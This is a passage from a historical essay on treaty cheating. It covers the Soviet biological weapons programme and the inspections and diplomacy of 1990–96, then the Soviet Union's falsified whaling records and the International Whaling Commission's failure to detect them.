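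The US government nevertheless presented the two charges together. In January 1984 it sent Congress its first report on Soviet violations of arms control agreements. One sentence of the report, quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, accuses the Soviets both of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme and of involvement in the "production, transfer and use of toxins". The charge about the weapons programme was correct, but readers who had followed the argument about the bees had a reason to distrust both charges, especially as Washington could not publish the secret intelligence behind either.

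The damage this did is hard to measure. It may have been small, since sceptics could have judged each accusation on its merits and the Soviet Union would have denied everything anyway. But without an inspectorate, other governments mostly had to decide how far to trust the accuser, and one doubtful charge can make the accuser's other charges harder to believe. In her account of the later treaty talks, Rissanen (2002) argues that a working verification system would leave less room for loose accusations. Such a system would also have helped the United States, which had a sound accusation but no good way to prove it.

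### Pasechnik and the private approach

By the mid-1980s, British and American intelligence had what *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly 2002) calls an impressive catalogue of information suggesting a Soviet offensive programme after 1975. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the inspection visits described below, writes that the Sverdlovsk outbreak led to no concerted international response, and that the catalogue did not attract the attention of senior policy makers, who took notice only after a defector came forward.

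Vladimir Pasechnik directed the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad, one of Biopreparat's main research institutes. He defected to Britain in late October 1989 and described the kind of work under way and its scale. In mid-March 1990 the British and American governments jointly asked Moscow to end the programme.

The detection lag is the time between the start of a violation and the moment when the other parties have evidence they will act on. For the Soviet programme it was about fifteen years, counting from the treaty's entry into force in March 1975. The suspicions of 1980 do not shorten it much, because nobody did more than complain.

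Even in 1990 Britain and the United States acted quietly. Gorbachev was dealing with German reunification, the break-up of the Warsaw Pact and demands for independence in the Baltic republics, and Western leaders wanted agreements with him on several of these. Kelly says the political turmoil tended to reduce the pressure they could apply. Acting quietly was reasonable, since a public quarrel might have strengthened the Soviet hardliners. But it also made Gorbachev's repeated denials less risky for him, because only the people he was lying to in private heard them.

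The turmoil also helped investigators. Kelly thinks nobody could have conducted such an investigation earlier. In 1990 Gorbachev invited British and American experts to visit Biopreparat sites, and an earlier Soviet leader would probably have refused to let them in.

### The visits of 1991

The two sides first had to negotiate how long the visits would last, what counted as a site, which vaccinations the visitors needed and how they could record what they saw. They also agreed in advance which places the visitors would see. This gave Soviet officials time to clean up and prepare a cover story for each institute.

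In January 1991 the team visited four institutes, including Pasechnik's own. It had chosen places he knew well.

At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol test chambers by claiming that the rooms were under quarantine. The two sides also argued over access to a chamber for testing explosive dispersal. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted that they were working on smallpox. Senior officials then contradicted them but could not properly explain why the virus was there.

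At the Leningrad institute, the hosts said that the explosive test chambers were for agricultural projects and that the milling machines were for grinding salt. These explanations were weak, and the visitors could compare them with Pasechnik's account. Without that account, visitors would have found the explanation about salt harder to dismiss.

Soviet officials wanted visits in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team went to four American sites, three of which had belonged to the old US weapons programme. It saw derelict filling lines, decaying storage bunkers and partly dismantled test chambers, and claimed that the Americans had mothballed their capability rather than destroyed it.

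Alibek took part in these exchanges on the Soviet side, and has since said that the American trip convinced him that the United States had no weapons programme. According to CISSM (2013), he became the second major defector when he moved to the United States in the autumn of 1992. He knew more about Biopreparat as a whole than Pasechnik did, and he confirmed that Soviet officials had deceived the visitors before and during the 1991 visits.

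### An admission and a failed agreement

Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the 1979 outbreak, became the leader of an independent Russia after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Under American pressure, he admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, and that it had continued until March of that year. He banned the work by decree in April. In May a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause" of the outbreak.

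Yeltsin had conceded far more than Gorbachev, but he could not or would not follow through. According to Leitenberg's summary for CISSM, Yeltsin promised to dismiss the officers who had run the programme, then left them in their posts. The chairman of the committee he had created to oversee biological disarmament publicly doubted that the Sverdlovsk anthrax came from the laboratory. By September, after further defections, Britain and the United States were saying that the programme was still running.

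That month the three governments signed a joint statement in Moscow, which began the Trilateral Process. Russia declared that it had stopped offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30 per cent. It agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. The governments also planned reciprocal visits to military sites.

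The process began badly in November 1992, when British and American experts went to St Petersburg (formerly Leningrad) to observe a Russian commission of inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. According to Kelly, the observers asked all the questions while the Russian investigators looked on. The commission then concluded that the institute was not currently doing anything wrong.

The proper inspections took place in October 1993 and January 1994, when the visitors saw four sites. The rules required only 24 hours' notice, but the visitors often announced a Monday visit on the Friday before. Three sites had features that were hard to explain by civilian work, such as hardened buildings for large-scale production, aerosol test chambers and space for lines to fill weapons. But the agreement allowed only four sites in each round, and officials defined a site by its legal ownership. The visitors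 therefore had to give up one of their other visits if they wanted to see a neighbouring plant in the same complex.

The Russians were entitled to inspect Western sites in return, and in early 1994 they visited three in the United States and one in Britain. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which let the visitors in only after Vice-President Al Gore personally intervened. One of the two had been a weapons plant in the Second World War, and the Russians found equipment there that plainly dated from the 1940s. The British site belonged to Evans Medical, which had packaged anthrax vaccine for troops in the 1991 Gulf War and managed to show that it had never done anything the treaty forbids.

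Neither Britain nor the United States seriously suspected any of these companies. They had wanted to investigate only Russia, but it could always answer a request with one of its own, and each exchange drew attention away from Russia's programme. Kelly thinks tougher negotiation might have prevented this, although he says reciprocity kept the process going.

The military sites were the larger obstacle. In Kelly's view, Biopreparat was only at the edge of the programme. The three governments spent 1994 discussing rules for visiting military laboratories. Russia wanted visits to last no more than two days and to have objectives that both sides had agreed beforehand. Britain and the United States gave a confidential account of their own past programmes. Russia's account came in the autumn and fell well short of what they expected. Neither Western country ever inspected a Russian military site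 under the agreement.

Leitenberg says that Russian negotiators caused the talks to fail, and that Yeltsin had lost interest long before they ended in 1996. Kelly agrees that Russia's refusal to account for its programme was a major reason for the failure, but he also blames a lack of collective resolve. The last event he records is an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister to the American secretary of state, who did not answer it. Both men are probably right. Russia had the most to hide, but it only had to hold out until Western governments turned to other business with Moscow that looked more likely to succeed.

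Secrecy also kept public pressure low. In February 1993 a British minister told Parliament that it would be premature to judge Russian research until the Trilateral Process was complete, which it never was (Hansard, 1993). A year later another minister refused to reveal what the government had learned, because the parties had agreed to exchange information only in confidence (Hansard, 1994). In 1999, three years after the talks ended, the government still declined to name the four Russian sites (Hansard, 1999).

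The process did confirm Pasechnik's account of the sites the teams visited, and it led to the destruction of some equipment at Obolensk. Western aid programmes later paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities, and Leitenberg thinks the resulting access gave good assurance that these facilities were doing civilian work. He adds that virtually no weapons or know-how seem to have spread to other countries. Kelly was less confident in 2002, partly because many of the old directors were still in charge.

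### Could inspectors have caught the programme, or only a defector?

Supporters of inspections can point out that the visitors learned a good deal in a short time, despite determined resistance. A permanent inspectorate could have returned, taken samples, read documents and questioned staff separately. The smallpox admission at Koltsovo suggests that some employees would have revealed what they were supposed to hide.

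But the visitors relied on Pasechnik to tell them where to go and what to look for, and on satellite pictures to help them plan. The programme's 40 to 50 facilities were scattered among a much larger number of ordinary laboratories and drug plants. Kelly concedes that even with this help, the visits did not produce a "smoking gun". In 2002 he doubted that any existing inspection procedure could establish whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons.

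The sites were also unusually revealing, because the Soviet Union had built them without expecting foreign visitors. If the BWC had provided for inspections from the start, Soviet planners would presumably have hidden the explosive test chambers better or put them on military bases. They could also have relied even more on spare factory capacity.

Inspections might have done more good by discouraging the programme than by exposing it. Zilinskas argues that the leadership expanded the programme partly because it thought it could keep it secret. A treaty with inspectors would have made secrecy less certain, and evading them would have made the weapons slower and more expensive to develop. Nobody can say whether this would have changed the decision of 1971. Still, deterrence is a better argument for inspections than detection, because the visits of the 1990s don't support the claim that inspectors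 would have caught the programme.

The opposite claim, that only a defector could have exposed the programme, is closer to what happened. Satellites could show buildings but not what people were growing inside them, and a decade of intelligence reports had not persuaded senior politicians. Kelly, who had professional reasons to value inspections, calls defectors' information crucial to reaching definite conclusions.

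Yet Sverdlovsk was nearly an exception. Meselson's team did not need a defector; it needed the names and addresses of the dead, a street map and old weather reports. Another team with the same access in 1979 could have disproved the meat story within months. The Soviet government would then have had to explain why it had lied about an accident at a vaccine laboratory, although this would not have proved that the laboratory was making weapons.

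Iraq is another case against the claim. It made its first admission before its important defector left, although Kelly compares it with the Soviet Union as a country that denied everything until such a defector spoke. By early 1995 UN inspectors had traced imports of far more bacterial growth medium than Iraqi hospitals could have used. In July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. Hussein Kamel, a senior official, defected in August, which forced Iraq to admit that it had also filled weapons with them. The inspectors had much greater powers than any treaty is likely to give, because Iraq had lost a war, but they got the first admission by using trade records.

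A defector's account did not end the programme either. After Pasechnik spoke, Gorbachev denied that it existed, his officials disguised its laboratories, and the work continued for more than two years. The confession came from a new government that had less reason to protect the old one's secrets. Neither Pasechnik nor Alibek could fully describe the army's own institutes, which have stayed closed to outsiders.

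### Where the dispute stands now

In its April 2025 compliance report, the U.S. State Department (2025) assesses that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, in violation of the BWC, and that it "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. In 2014, Leitenberg had written only that there was no way of knowing whether the closed military laboratories still did offensive work.

The published evidence does not settle the matter. The report cites expensive renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists once turned viruses into weapons. It also says that Russia's annual declarations under the treaty have never disclosed its military sites. Both are suspicious, but a country could also renovate and conceal a defensive laboratory. The stronger conclusion may rest on secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check, much as in 1984. American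 and Russian officials did not discuss the issue in 2024, though Washington imposed sanctions that May on Russian organisations it linked to chemical and biological weapons.

Russia rejects such findings. In 2021 its foreign ministry dismissed an earlier edition of the report as "information noise", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Russian defence ministry in turn accused Ukraine of breaking the BWC in American-funded laboratories. The ministry cited newly declassified American papers that it says include a map of laboratories that studied plague, anthrax and Ebola. Public health laboratories also study dangerous germs, so such a map would not show that anyone was making weapons.

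A death in Siberia recently raised some of the same questions as Sverdlovsk. PBS News' *What to know about a Russian lab worker's death* (2026) reported that local officials had confirmed in early October 2026 that a worker at an anti-plague institute in Irkutsk had fallen ill and died. Russia denied that she had died of plague or that there had been a laboratory accident. The World Health Organization wanted to know what had caused her pneumonia and why officials had at first monitored nearly 200 of her contacts, according to *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026). On 7 October, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (Knox, 2026) reported that the US State Department had then sent Moscow a formal request for information. Nothing in these reports points to weapons work, but foreign governments still had to ask Russia for the facts, as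 they had in 1980.

The most serious attempt to give the BWC its own inspectors failed in 2001. The negotiators had a mandate to seek measures that were reliable but also "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2024). Donald Mahley, the American ambassador, rejected the draft protocol that July, arguing that the traditional approach to arms control was "not a workable structure for biological weapons".

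Part of the opposition to the plan for investigating everyone came from the drug industry, and Kelly traces some of that to the Russian visits to Pfizer. Those visits were part of an effort to investigate Soviet cheating, which thus helped to defeat the plan. The following April the Bush administration declined to certify that Russia was complying with the BWC. Rissanen points out that this hampered an American programme to make Russia's old weapons complex less dangerous.

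Interest in verification has since revived. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. Software might find odd patterns in purchases, publications or satellite images, but it would still reveal little about what happens inside a closed military laboratory unless the state that owns it agrees to supply the data.

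Verification is one of seven subjects covered by the working group that is trying to strengthen the treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing* (2026) reports that delegates made progress in August on a body to review new science, but remained deeply divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. They have five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for the treaty's 2027 review conference.

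## How did the Soviet Union hide about 180,000 whale kills?

The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret partly because very few people knew about it, but the whaling fleets could not hide their catches from their own crews. Each of the two biggest Soviet fleets employed more than a thousand people. Crews butchered whales on the open decks of factory ships, large vessels that processed what smaller catcher boats killed, so anyone on deck could see a protected whale come up the slipway. The crews usually recorded these catches accurately, and officials later rewrote the records to deceive the IWC.

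### The corrected record

Historians can count the hidden catch only because some of the true records survived. Inspectors and scientists wrote secret reports on each season, and many of these were still in Russian archives after the Cold War. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) describes how research institutes had orders to destroy the original form for each whale after a few months. The biologist Dmitriy Tormosov thought this wasted good data and secretly kept more than 57,000 forms, which cover fifteen years of one fleet's whaling.

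Ivashchenko and Clapham used such records to calculate their totals of 534,119 whales killed, 178,726 of them unreported. The table gives their figures for the species most relevant here.

| Species and ocean | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue (including pygmy blue), Antarctic | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Minke, Antarctic | 17,079 | 49,905 |
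| Sei, Antarctic | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Sperm, Antarctic | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| Sperm, North Pacific | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| Right, North Pacific | 11 | 681 |
| Sei, North Pacific | 11,363 | 7,698 |
| All species, both oceans | 355,383 | 532,513 |

The bottom line is about 1,600 whales short of the headline total, a gap of only 0.3 per cent that hardly matters. The totals differ because they make different allowances for a few North Pacific seasons in which the true records of sperm whale catches are missing. The larger allowance comes from *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2013).

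The Soviet Union also reported some whales it had not killed. It declared about 8,000 more Antarctic fin whales than its fleets took, and it over-reported fin and sei whales in the North Pacific. Among the species that Moscow under-reported, about 190,000 whales are missing from the record, while about 13,000 of the whales in the record were either invented or belonged to a different species. The figure of about 180,000 is the difference between these two numbers, so it understates how much of the record was false. Many other entries gave the wrong sex or length for whales that the fleets did kill.

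NOAA Fisheries (2015), the American fisheries agency, reports an estimate that industrial whaling killed about 3 million whales in the twentieth century. The hidden Soviet catch was about 6 per cent of that. It did disproportionate harm because most of it came after legal whaling had depleted several of the populations involved.

### From the true record to the false one

A form called a whale passport went with each whale from the catcher boat to the factory ship. The catcher's crew filled in the front with the species and the time and position of the kill. On the factory ship, scientists measured the carcass and recorded its length and sex on the back, along with whether a female was pregnant or producing milk. A seaman also entered the main facts in the ship's journal.

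Every day or every week, the whaling inspector and an officer called the Engineer of Whaling went through these entries and "cleaned" them. They deleted records of calves, nursing mothers and whales well below the minimum length, along with otherwise legal whales killed in a closed area or season. They either deleted protected species or relabeled them as fin, sei or minke whales, which whalers could usually take legally. At the end of the voyage they edited everything again, sometimes with help from the fleet's scientists, and left in a few violations to make the data look realistic.

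The fleets then sent the results to the Ministry of Fisheries in Moscow. One former inspector remembers fleets sending false data straight to the international statistics bureau in Norway. But Ivashchenko and colleagues think the ministry normally coordinated the figures, since somebody had to keep the fleets' combined reported catch within the Soviet quota.

The officials used rough rules for reporting one species as another. According to the 1967 inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet in the North Pacific, an undersized fin whale was reported as a legal sei whale, a blue whale as a fin whale, and a right whale as two humpbacks. Such substitutions probably explain many of the invented whales. A fleet had to account for the oil and meat it brought home, and reporting extra fin whales could explain products from whales it could not admit to killing.

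The historian Kurkpatrick Dorsey has suggested another reason for exaggerating catches. Whalers of all nations shared one Antarctic limit for many years, so a fleet that exaggerated its catch could end the season early and then keep hunting without competitors. Ivashchenko and Clapham did not test this properly, but from a quick look at the data they doubt that the exaggeration was large enough to work.

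The first whale that Yuri Mikhalev ever examined, as a young biologist on the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* in 1964, was a Bryde's whale from the Gulf of Aden. It had three ridges along its head, which no other species has, but the senior biologist logged it as a sei whale. When Mikhalev pointed out the ridges, the biologist replied that the KGB commissar on board had told him what to write, according to *A Whale of a Deception* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2009). Bryde's whales live only in warm water, and the fleet was supposed to be hunting only in the Antarctic, so a correct entry would have shown that it had started hunting early.

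Officials changed lengths more subtly, adding half a metre or a metre to whales that were slightly too short. They also used length to calculate the weight of the catch, so these additions raised the recorded tonnage. To bring it back down, they sometimes recorded larger whales as shorter than they were. The resulting data had almost no whales below the legal minimum, a spike just above it and too few in the next size group. Officials usually left the same whales' other biological measurements unchanged, so the altered lengths did not match them.

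The false figures could be far from the truth. For the 1966–67 season, the Soviet Union reported that the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* fleet had taken 2,727 whales, all of legal species, when it had taken 5,127. On its way south, the fleet had detoured into the Arabian Sea and killed 238 humpbacks in ten days.

Some of the secret reports are also false. In 1967 the *Dalniy Vostok*'s scientists and inspectors recorded 132 right, 124 gray and 43 blue whales. The same fleet's production report, which was just as secret, leaves out all three species and lists 267 humpbacks, although the fleet had caught only 36. Humpbacks were also protected by then, so this would not have helped to deceive the IWC. Perhaps the fleet's managers were replacing whales they did not want to report with humpbacks of about the same total weight. Where the reports conflict, Ivashchenko and colleagues rely on the scientists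 and inspectors, because people who had sailed with the fleets told them that their figures were the true ones.

Falsification continued after foreign observers came aboard in 1972. Crews on at least one fleet used the term "green whales" for kills they left out of the records and "air whales" for recorded kills that never happened.

With so many witnesses, the state also had to control what people told outsiders. Crews went ashore in foreign ports in groups of three or four, each with a Communist Party member or an officer in charge. On the voyage home, they received instructions on what to say if anyone asked how many whales they had caught. The state classified all the true data, including doctoral dissertations that used them. Once, when their ship passed close to the Turkish coast, Mikhalev remarked to his captain that somebody might be tempted to swim ashore. The captain replied that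 he had orders to put the ship between the swimmer and the beach, and to run the man over if that failed.

### One fleet's catch in Blue Whale Units

The BWU lets us add up a mixed catch and compare it with the Antarctic limit. From 1959–60 to 1961–62 the Soviet Union officially agreed to take no more than 3,000 units a season, a fifth of the total. In the last of those seasons it had four fleets in the Antarctic. A secret report on one of them, the *Sovetskaya Rossiya*, lists 131 blue, 796 fin, 2,176 humpback and 646 sei whales. In units, that comes to:

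131 + 796/2 + 2,176/2.5 + 646/6 = 131 + 398 + 870.4 + 107.7 ≈ 1,507 units

That is half the national limit, from one fleet out of four. The fleet also killed 1,274 sperm whales and 23 right whales, but the BWU covered neither species.

The true Antarctic figure is probably lower, because the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* also hunted in the North Pacific that year, where the limit did not apply. Clapham, Mikhalev and colleagues, in *Catches of Humpback Whales, Megaptera novaeangliae, by the Soviet Union* (2009), count only 1,688 humpbacks for the fleet in the Southern Ocean. Ivashchenko and Clapham also give two totals for the season, 5,046 whales and 4,068, and the smaller one may be the Antarctic part. Even if both lower numbers are right, and the whales taken elsewhere included as many blue and fin whales as possible, the species that counted most toward the limit, the fleet would still have taken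 about 1,000 units in the Antarctic. An equal share of the Soviet limit was 750.

By 1966–67, the limit for all three Soviet fleets in the Antarctic was 1,067 units, and the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* alone took 1,017.8 that season. The other two fleets could have stayed within the limit only by catching about 49 units between them, or fewer than 100 fin whales. Two years later, the three fleets together took 2,674 units.

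### Why the fleets needed illegal whales

The state owned the fleets, and the State Planning Committee set them monthly, annual and five-year production targets. Workers who met a target received a bonus of 25 per cent of their salary, which rose to 60 per cent if they beat the target by 20 per cent. Each month counted separately, so a surplus in one month did not make up for a shortfall in the next, and crews had no reason to slow down after a successful month. Basic pay also doubled once the factory ship was south of 40° S. Whaling jobs were among the best paid in the country, and people competed hard for them.

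The planners often based a fleet's target for the next year on what it had just produced. For 1961–62 they told the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* to produce 128,500 tons, and it produced about 141,900. The next target was 138,150 tons, and the fleet produced about 154,000. To keep earning the same bonus, a crew had to kill more whales each year from shrinking populations.

The 60 per cent bonus was probably hard to earn over a full year. In the reports they examined, Ivashchenko and colleagues found only one fleet that had beaten an annual target by a fifth, the *Dalniy Vostok* in 1967. Ivashchenko and Clapham later added the *Sovetskaya Rossiya*, which exceeded its plan by 36.4 per cent in 1966–67. Both fleets relied on illegal catches in those seasons.

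The targets were for "gross output", meaning the weight of whole whales. The ministry had taken this measure over from fishing, where it made some sense because most of a fish ends up as product, but whalers threw away much of each whale. Carcasses that had rotted during a long tow still counted towards the plan once measured, and crews pushed some of them back into the sea without taking even the blubber. The fleets were therefore killing many protected whales just to meet the targets.

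The biologist Alfred Berzin, who worked on Soviet whaling ships from the 1950s, thought this was typical of the whole economy. His posthumous memoir, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (Berzin, 2008), describes a factory worker whose job was to make metal shavings, because the factory had to produce as much waste as planners had expected.

Managers also named unsuccessful captains and harpooners in their reports and could demote them. Punishments were much harsher under Stalin. The *Aleut*, the first Soviet factory ship, missed its target for the first time in 1937, and arrests followed. In 1938 the secret police arrested its captain, Dudnik, and accused him of planning to sell the fleet to a Japanese company. Nobody risked arrest for missing a target in the 1960s, but some of the senior men had started their careers when people did.

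Bonuses and fear explain why the crews wanted more whales, but not why Moscow set targets that the fleets could not reach legally. The officials knew that these targets required illegal whaling. According to figures from a meeting in Moscow, cited in a secret fleet report of 1962, 60 per cent of the Soviet fleets' kills in the Antarctic broke the rules.

The timing of the Soviet expansion probably explains much of the cheating. Between 1959 and 1963 the Soviet Union added five fleets, including the two largest factory ships ever built. The IWC then cut the Antarctic limit for all nations to 9,000 units for 1963–64 and to 4,500 two years later. To obey, Moscow would have had to idle new ships and find other work for thousands of people, in a system that promised everyone a job.

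Mikhalev heard something like this from the minister of fisheries, Alexander Ishkov. After Mikhalev and several other biologists complained about the illegal catches, the authorities stopped his pay for eight months. He kept writing letters until Ishkov summoned the group to Moscow. By Mikhalev's account, the minister offered to stop the whaling the next day if they could tell him what would replace the whale products in the Five-Year Plan. When Mikhalev said there would be no whales left for their grandchildren, Ishkov answered, "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job!" Mikhalev told this story decades later and may have embellished it, but it fits the ministry's behaviour.

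It is unclear whether the state made money from whaling. The online magazine Inverse doubts that the industry was ever profitable. Two historians of whaling calculated that Soviet whale oil cost 2.4 times as much to produce as to buy, but they used the false catch figures, which made the fleets look far less productive than they were. Some internal reports describe the big fleets as profitable until the end of the 1960s, but the state set the prices, so these reports don't prove much either.

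Whalers who asked questions got a justification similar to the one the KGB gave the weapons scientists. When Mikhalev raised the illegal catches with the commissar, the commissar said that the Japanese, the Norwegians and everyone else were doing the same. Others heard that the Soviet Union had started whaling late, so its catches were only a small part of the damage.

### The inspectors

The government inspectors on Soviet factory ships worked for the same ministry that ran the whaling and received the same production bonuses as the crew. Berzin recalls that the inspectors' manual ended with an instruction to do everything in their power to help meet the plan. One inspector on the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* was the son of Alexei Solyanik, the most famous Soviet whaling captain, whose own fleets were killing thousands of protected whales.

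If an inspector was too conscientious, the officers could get him drunk or invite him to spend a day on a catcher boat to learn about the work. That evening the boat would receive orders to search for whales a long way off, and the inspector would be gone for a week or more.

Most inspectors did not need such treatment, but some tried to do the job. In a frank report on the *Dalniy Vostok*'s 1966 season, the inspectors Sviridenko and Raskatov recorded that 4,391 of the fleet's 6,006 whales, or 73 per cent, were caught in violation of the rules. They explained that they had allowed every violation because legal whales alone would not have been enough to meet the plan, but the fleet still missed its target.

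In 1968 the inspectors on the same fleet at first enforced the rules. The fleet was finding many undersized sperm whales and hardly any legal ones, and the inspectors refused to let it hunt the small ones. After repeated appeals to Moscow, a vice-minister, Sergey Studenetskiy, sent a coded telegram suggesting that the inspectors work with the captains and take all measures necessary for "the unconditional fulfillment of the plan". By 23 May the fleet had begun what the inspectors called the "large-scale extermination of undersized whales".

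Later in the season two more telegrams arrived together. In one, Vladimir Kamentsev, the first vice-minister, called further hunting of illegal whales unacceptable. The other contained a suggestion that the fleet produce 12,000 tons more than planned. The inspectors acted on Kamentsev's telegram and gave the captains and harpooners their strictest warnings. Up to 40 per cent of the sperm whales in the groups they met were nursing mothers, so the captains held back, and the fleet caught nothing for three days. But in the autumn the fleet moved to the sperm whales' main breeding area, where the inspectors admitted that no fine or reprimand could slow the killing.

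Early in the season, while they were imposing strict penalties, illegal whales still made up 44.5 per cent of the output, and the fleet reached only 57.9 per cent of its monthly target. They concluded that whales in the North Pacific were so depleted that there was no point in talking about a legal hunt.

Kamentsev's motives are unknown. He may have cared about the rules, worried about being caught, or wanted a telegram on file to protect himself if something went wrong. Whatever his motive, the warning did little for the whales, because the ministry that sent it had also demanded more output.

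A similar case occurred in 1968 in the *Vladivostok* fleet, also in the North Pacific. Its inspector cabled Moscow that the fleet was killing bowhead whales, protected since 1946, and asked the captain to leave the area. The captain kept whaling for another two weeks, until the ministry told him to stop. The inspector listed 869 illegally caught whales for the season, but the ministry imposed only 91 fines, on 21 people. They paid a total of 1,540 roubles, about 73 roubles each. That was roughly a week's average pay on a whaling fleet, and much less than a good bonus.

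The ministry seems to have been most willing to fine people for killing calves and nursing mothers, and to have cared little whether a species was protected. In September 1967 the *Dalniy Vostok* was behind on its plan, so it went into the Sea of Okhotsk and killed 126 right whales, most of them in about a week. It beat that month's output target by 69 per cent. The fleet took 132 right whales that year, and the inspectors recorded a fine for only one of them.

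### What the hidden catch did

Humpbacks suffered most. In 1949 the IWC had set a limit of 1,250 Antarctic humpbacks a season, and in 1952 it cut the humpback season to three days. In 1959–60 and 1960–61, Soviet fleets killed 25,474 humpbacks in the Southern Ocean, almost all south of Australia, New Zealand and the Pacific islands. Humpbacks were common there, and killing them was the quickest way to meet the plan.

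The same whales migrated north every winter past shore stations in Australia and New Zealand, which hunted them legally. The two western stations were affected first. The *Slava* fleet killed more than 6,000 humpbacks in their part of the Antarctic in two seasons, and in 1959 the stations caught only 700 whales of their 1,175 quota. The decline was much faster on the eastern side, as the catches collected by Clapham and colleagues show.

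| Humpbacks caught | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangalooma, Queensland | 660 | 591 | 68 |
| Byron Bay, New South Wales | 150 | 140 | 105 |
| Norfolk Island | 170 | 170 | 4 |
| New Zealand | 361 | 80 | 32 |

The whalers at Tangalooma had filled their quota every year since 1952, but now they could not find enough whales, and the stations in eastern Australia and New Zealand had to close. These stations and other nations' Antarctic fleets had contributed to the decline by taking about 15,600 humpbacks from the same population since 1949. The Soviet fleets took more than that in two seasons, while the other whalers had declared their catches and kept to their quotas. A manager at Tangalooma estimating how many whales would pass the next year was working from catch figures that omitted most of the whales killed.

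Some whale populations recovered slowly. A 2008 population model estimated that humpbacks were at 27 to 31 per cent of their original number off eastern Australia, and at 20 to 25 per cent around the islands of Oceania. The right whales of the eastern North Pacific did worse. Few were left before the Soviet fleets arrived, and a 2011 study estimated that about 30 remained.

The cheating also harmed other whaling nations, though less visibly. In 1962, after years of argument, the five countries with Antarctic fleets divided the catch between them, and the Soviet Union accepted 20 per cent. The next season it took almost 34 per cent. As the stocks declined, the IWC cut the limit for everyone, so the honest fleets gave up whales partly because of a catch they did not know about. They might have faced cuts anyway, since the IWC had set its limits too high for years, against the advice of its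 own scientists.

The false data also led the IWC to make a decision that made things worse. Male sperm whales grow much larger than females, so the minimum length of 38 feet was meant to protect most of the females. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed huge numbers of undersized females. Fleet scientists reported in secret that some groups hunted in the 1960s were up to 95 per cent female. In their reports to the IWC, Soviet officials recorded many of these females as males of legal size.

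Other members concluded from the Soviet figures that whalers were taking too many males. To shift some of the hunting onto females, the IWC lowered the minimum length to 30 feet in 1972. (The North Pacific study gives the old limit as 35 feet, which had been the rule for land stations.) The change would have been reasonable if the figures had been true, but females were the ones in trouble, and whalers who had obeyed the old limit could now legally hunt them too.

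## Why did the whaling commission fail to stop the cheating?

People at IWC meetings had been talking about Soviet cheating for about twenty years by 1972, when the commission lowered the minimum length for sperm whales because of false Soviet figures. Rival whalers complained of it in the early 1950s, and scientists found signs of it in the data in the 1960s. But no government ever raised the matter formally, and nobody outside the Soviet Union seems to have guessed how many whales were missing.

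### The warning signs

The earliest complaints arose when other nations' whalers saw Soviet boats killing whales outside the Antarctic season. H. K. Salvesen, a prominent British whaler, tried to organise a boycott of the IWC's meeting in Moscow in the mid-1950s, but nobody joined him. Ivashchenko and Clapham point out that the Soviet Union was hiding relatively few whales at that time, so some of the suspicion may have come from general distrust of a communist state.

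The sightings continued, both out of season and in warm waters. Soviet officials said the fleets were stopping in the tropics to train their harpooners. Sidney Holt, a fisheries scientist who began advising the IWC in 1960, remembered many comments about these sightings in committees and corridors, but few got into the final reports.

Soviet votes also made some people suspicious. In the 1950s the Soviet Union had only one of the 16 to 20 fleets in the Antarctic, and its delegates usually supported conservation. They opposed opening an Antarctic sanctuary to whaling and backed a cut in the catch limit to 14,500 BWU, and said they were surprised when seven countries objected to the cut. At a series of meetings in Norway in 1960, whaling companies and officials heard the charge that the Russians voted for strict limits because they did not keep them, and that they saw the convention as a way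 to restrict their competitors. The charge was a shrewd reading of Soviet incentives, but the votes did not prove cheating, because an honest government that worried about whales would have voted the same way.

The number of Soviet fleets looked more suspicious. Between 1959 and 1962 the Soviet Union went from two Antarctic fleets to four, although two could easily have caught the 3,000 units it had agreed to take. Nobody raised this officially at the IWC. Other delegations may have assumed that Soviet planners did not mind losing money.

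That was a reasonable assumption, and the Soviet Union was not the only country with too many ships. When the five Antarctic whaling nations divided the catch in 1962, the Soviet Union received 5 per cent of the total for each of its fleets, slightly more than Japan or Norway received per fleet. It was stranger that the Soviet Union was still adding ships while other whalers were talking about cutting back. Its share in 1965–66, about 900 units for four fleets, was much harder to explain.

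Holt saw another sign when he served on the Committee of Three, a group of scientists the IWC had asked to estimate how many whales were left in the Antarctic. One of their main tools was catch per unit of effort, the number of whales a fleet kills for a given amount of hunting. As a population shrinks, whalers search longer for each whale, and the whales they catch tend to be smaller. Every other nation's figures showed both trends, but the Soviet figures were, as Holt put it, "all over the place".

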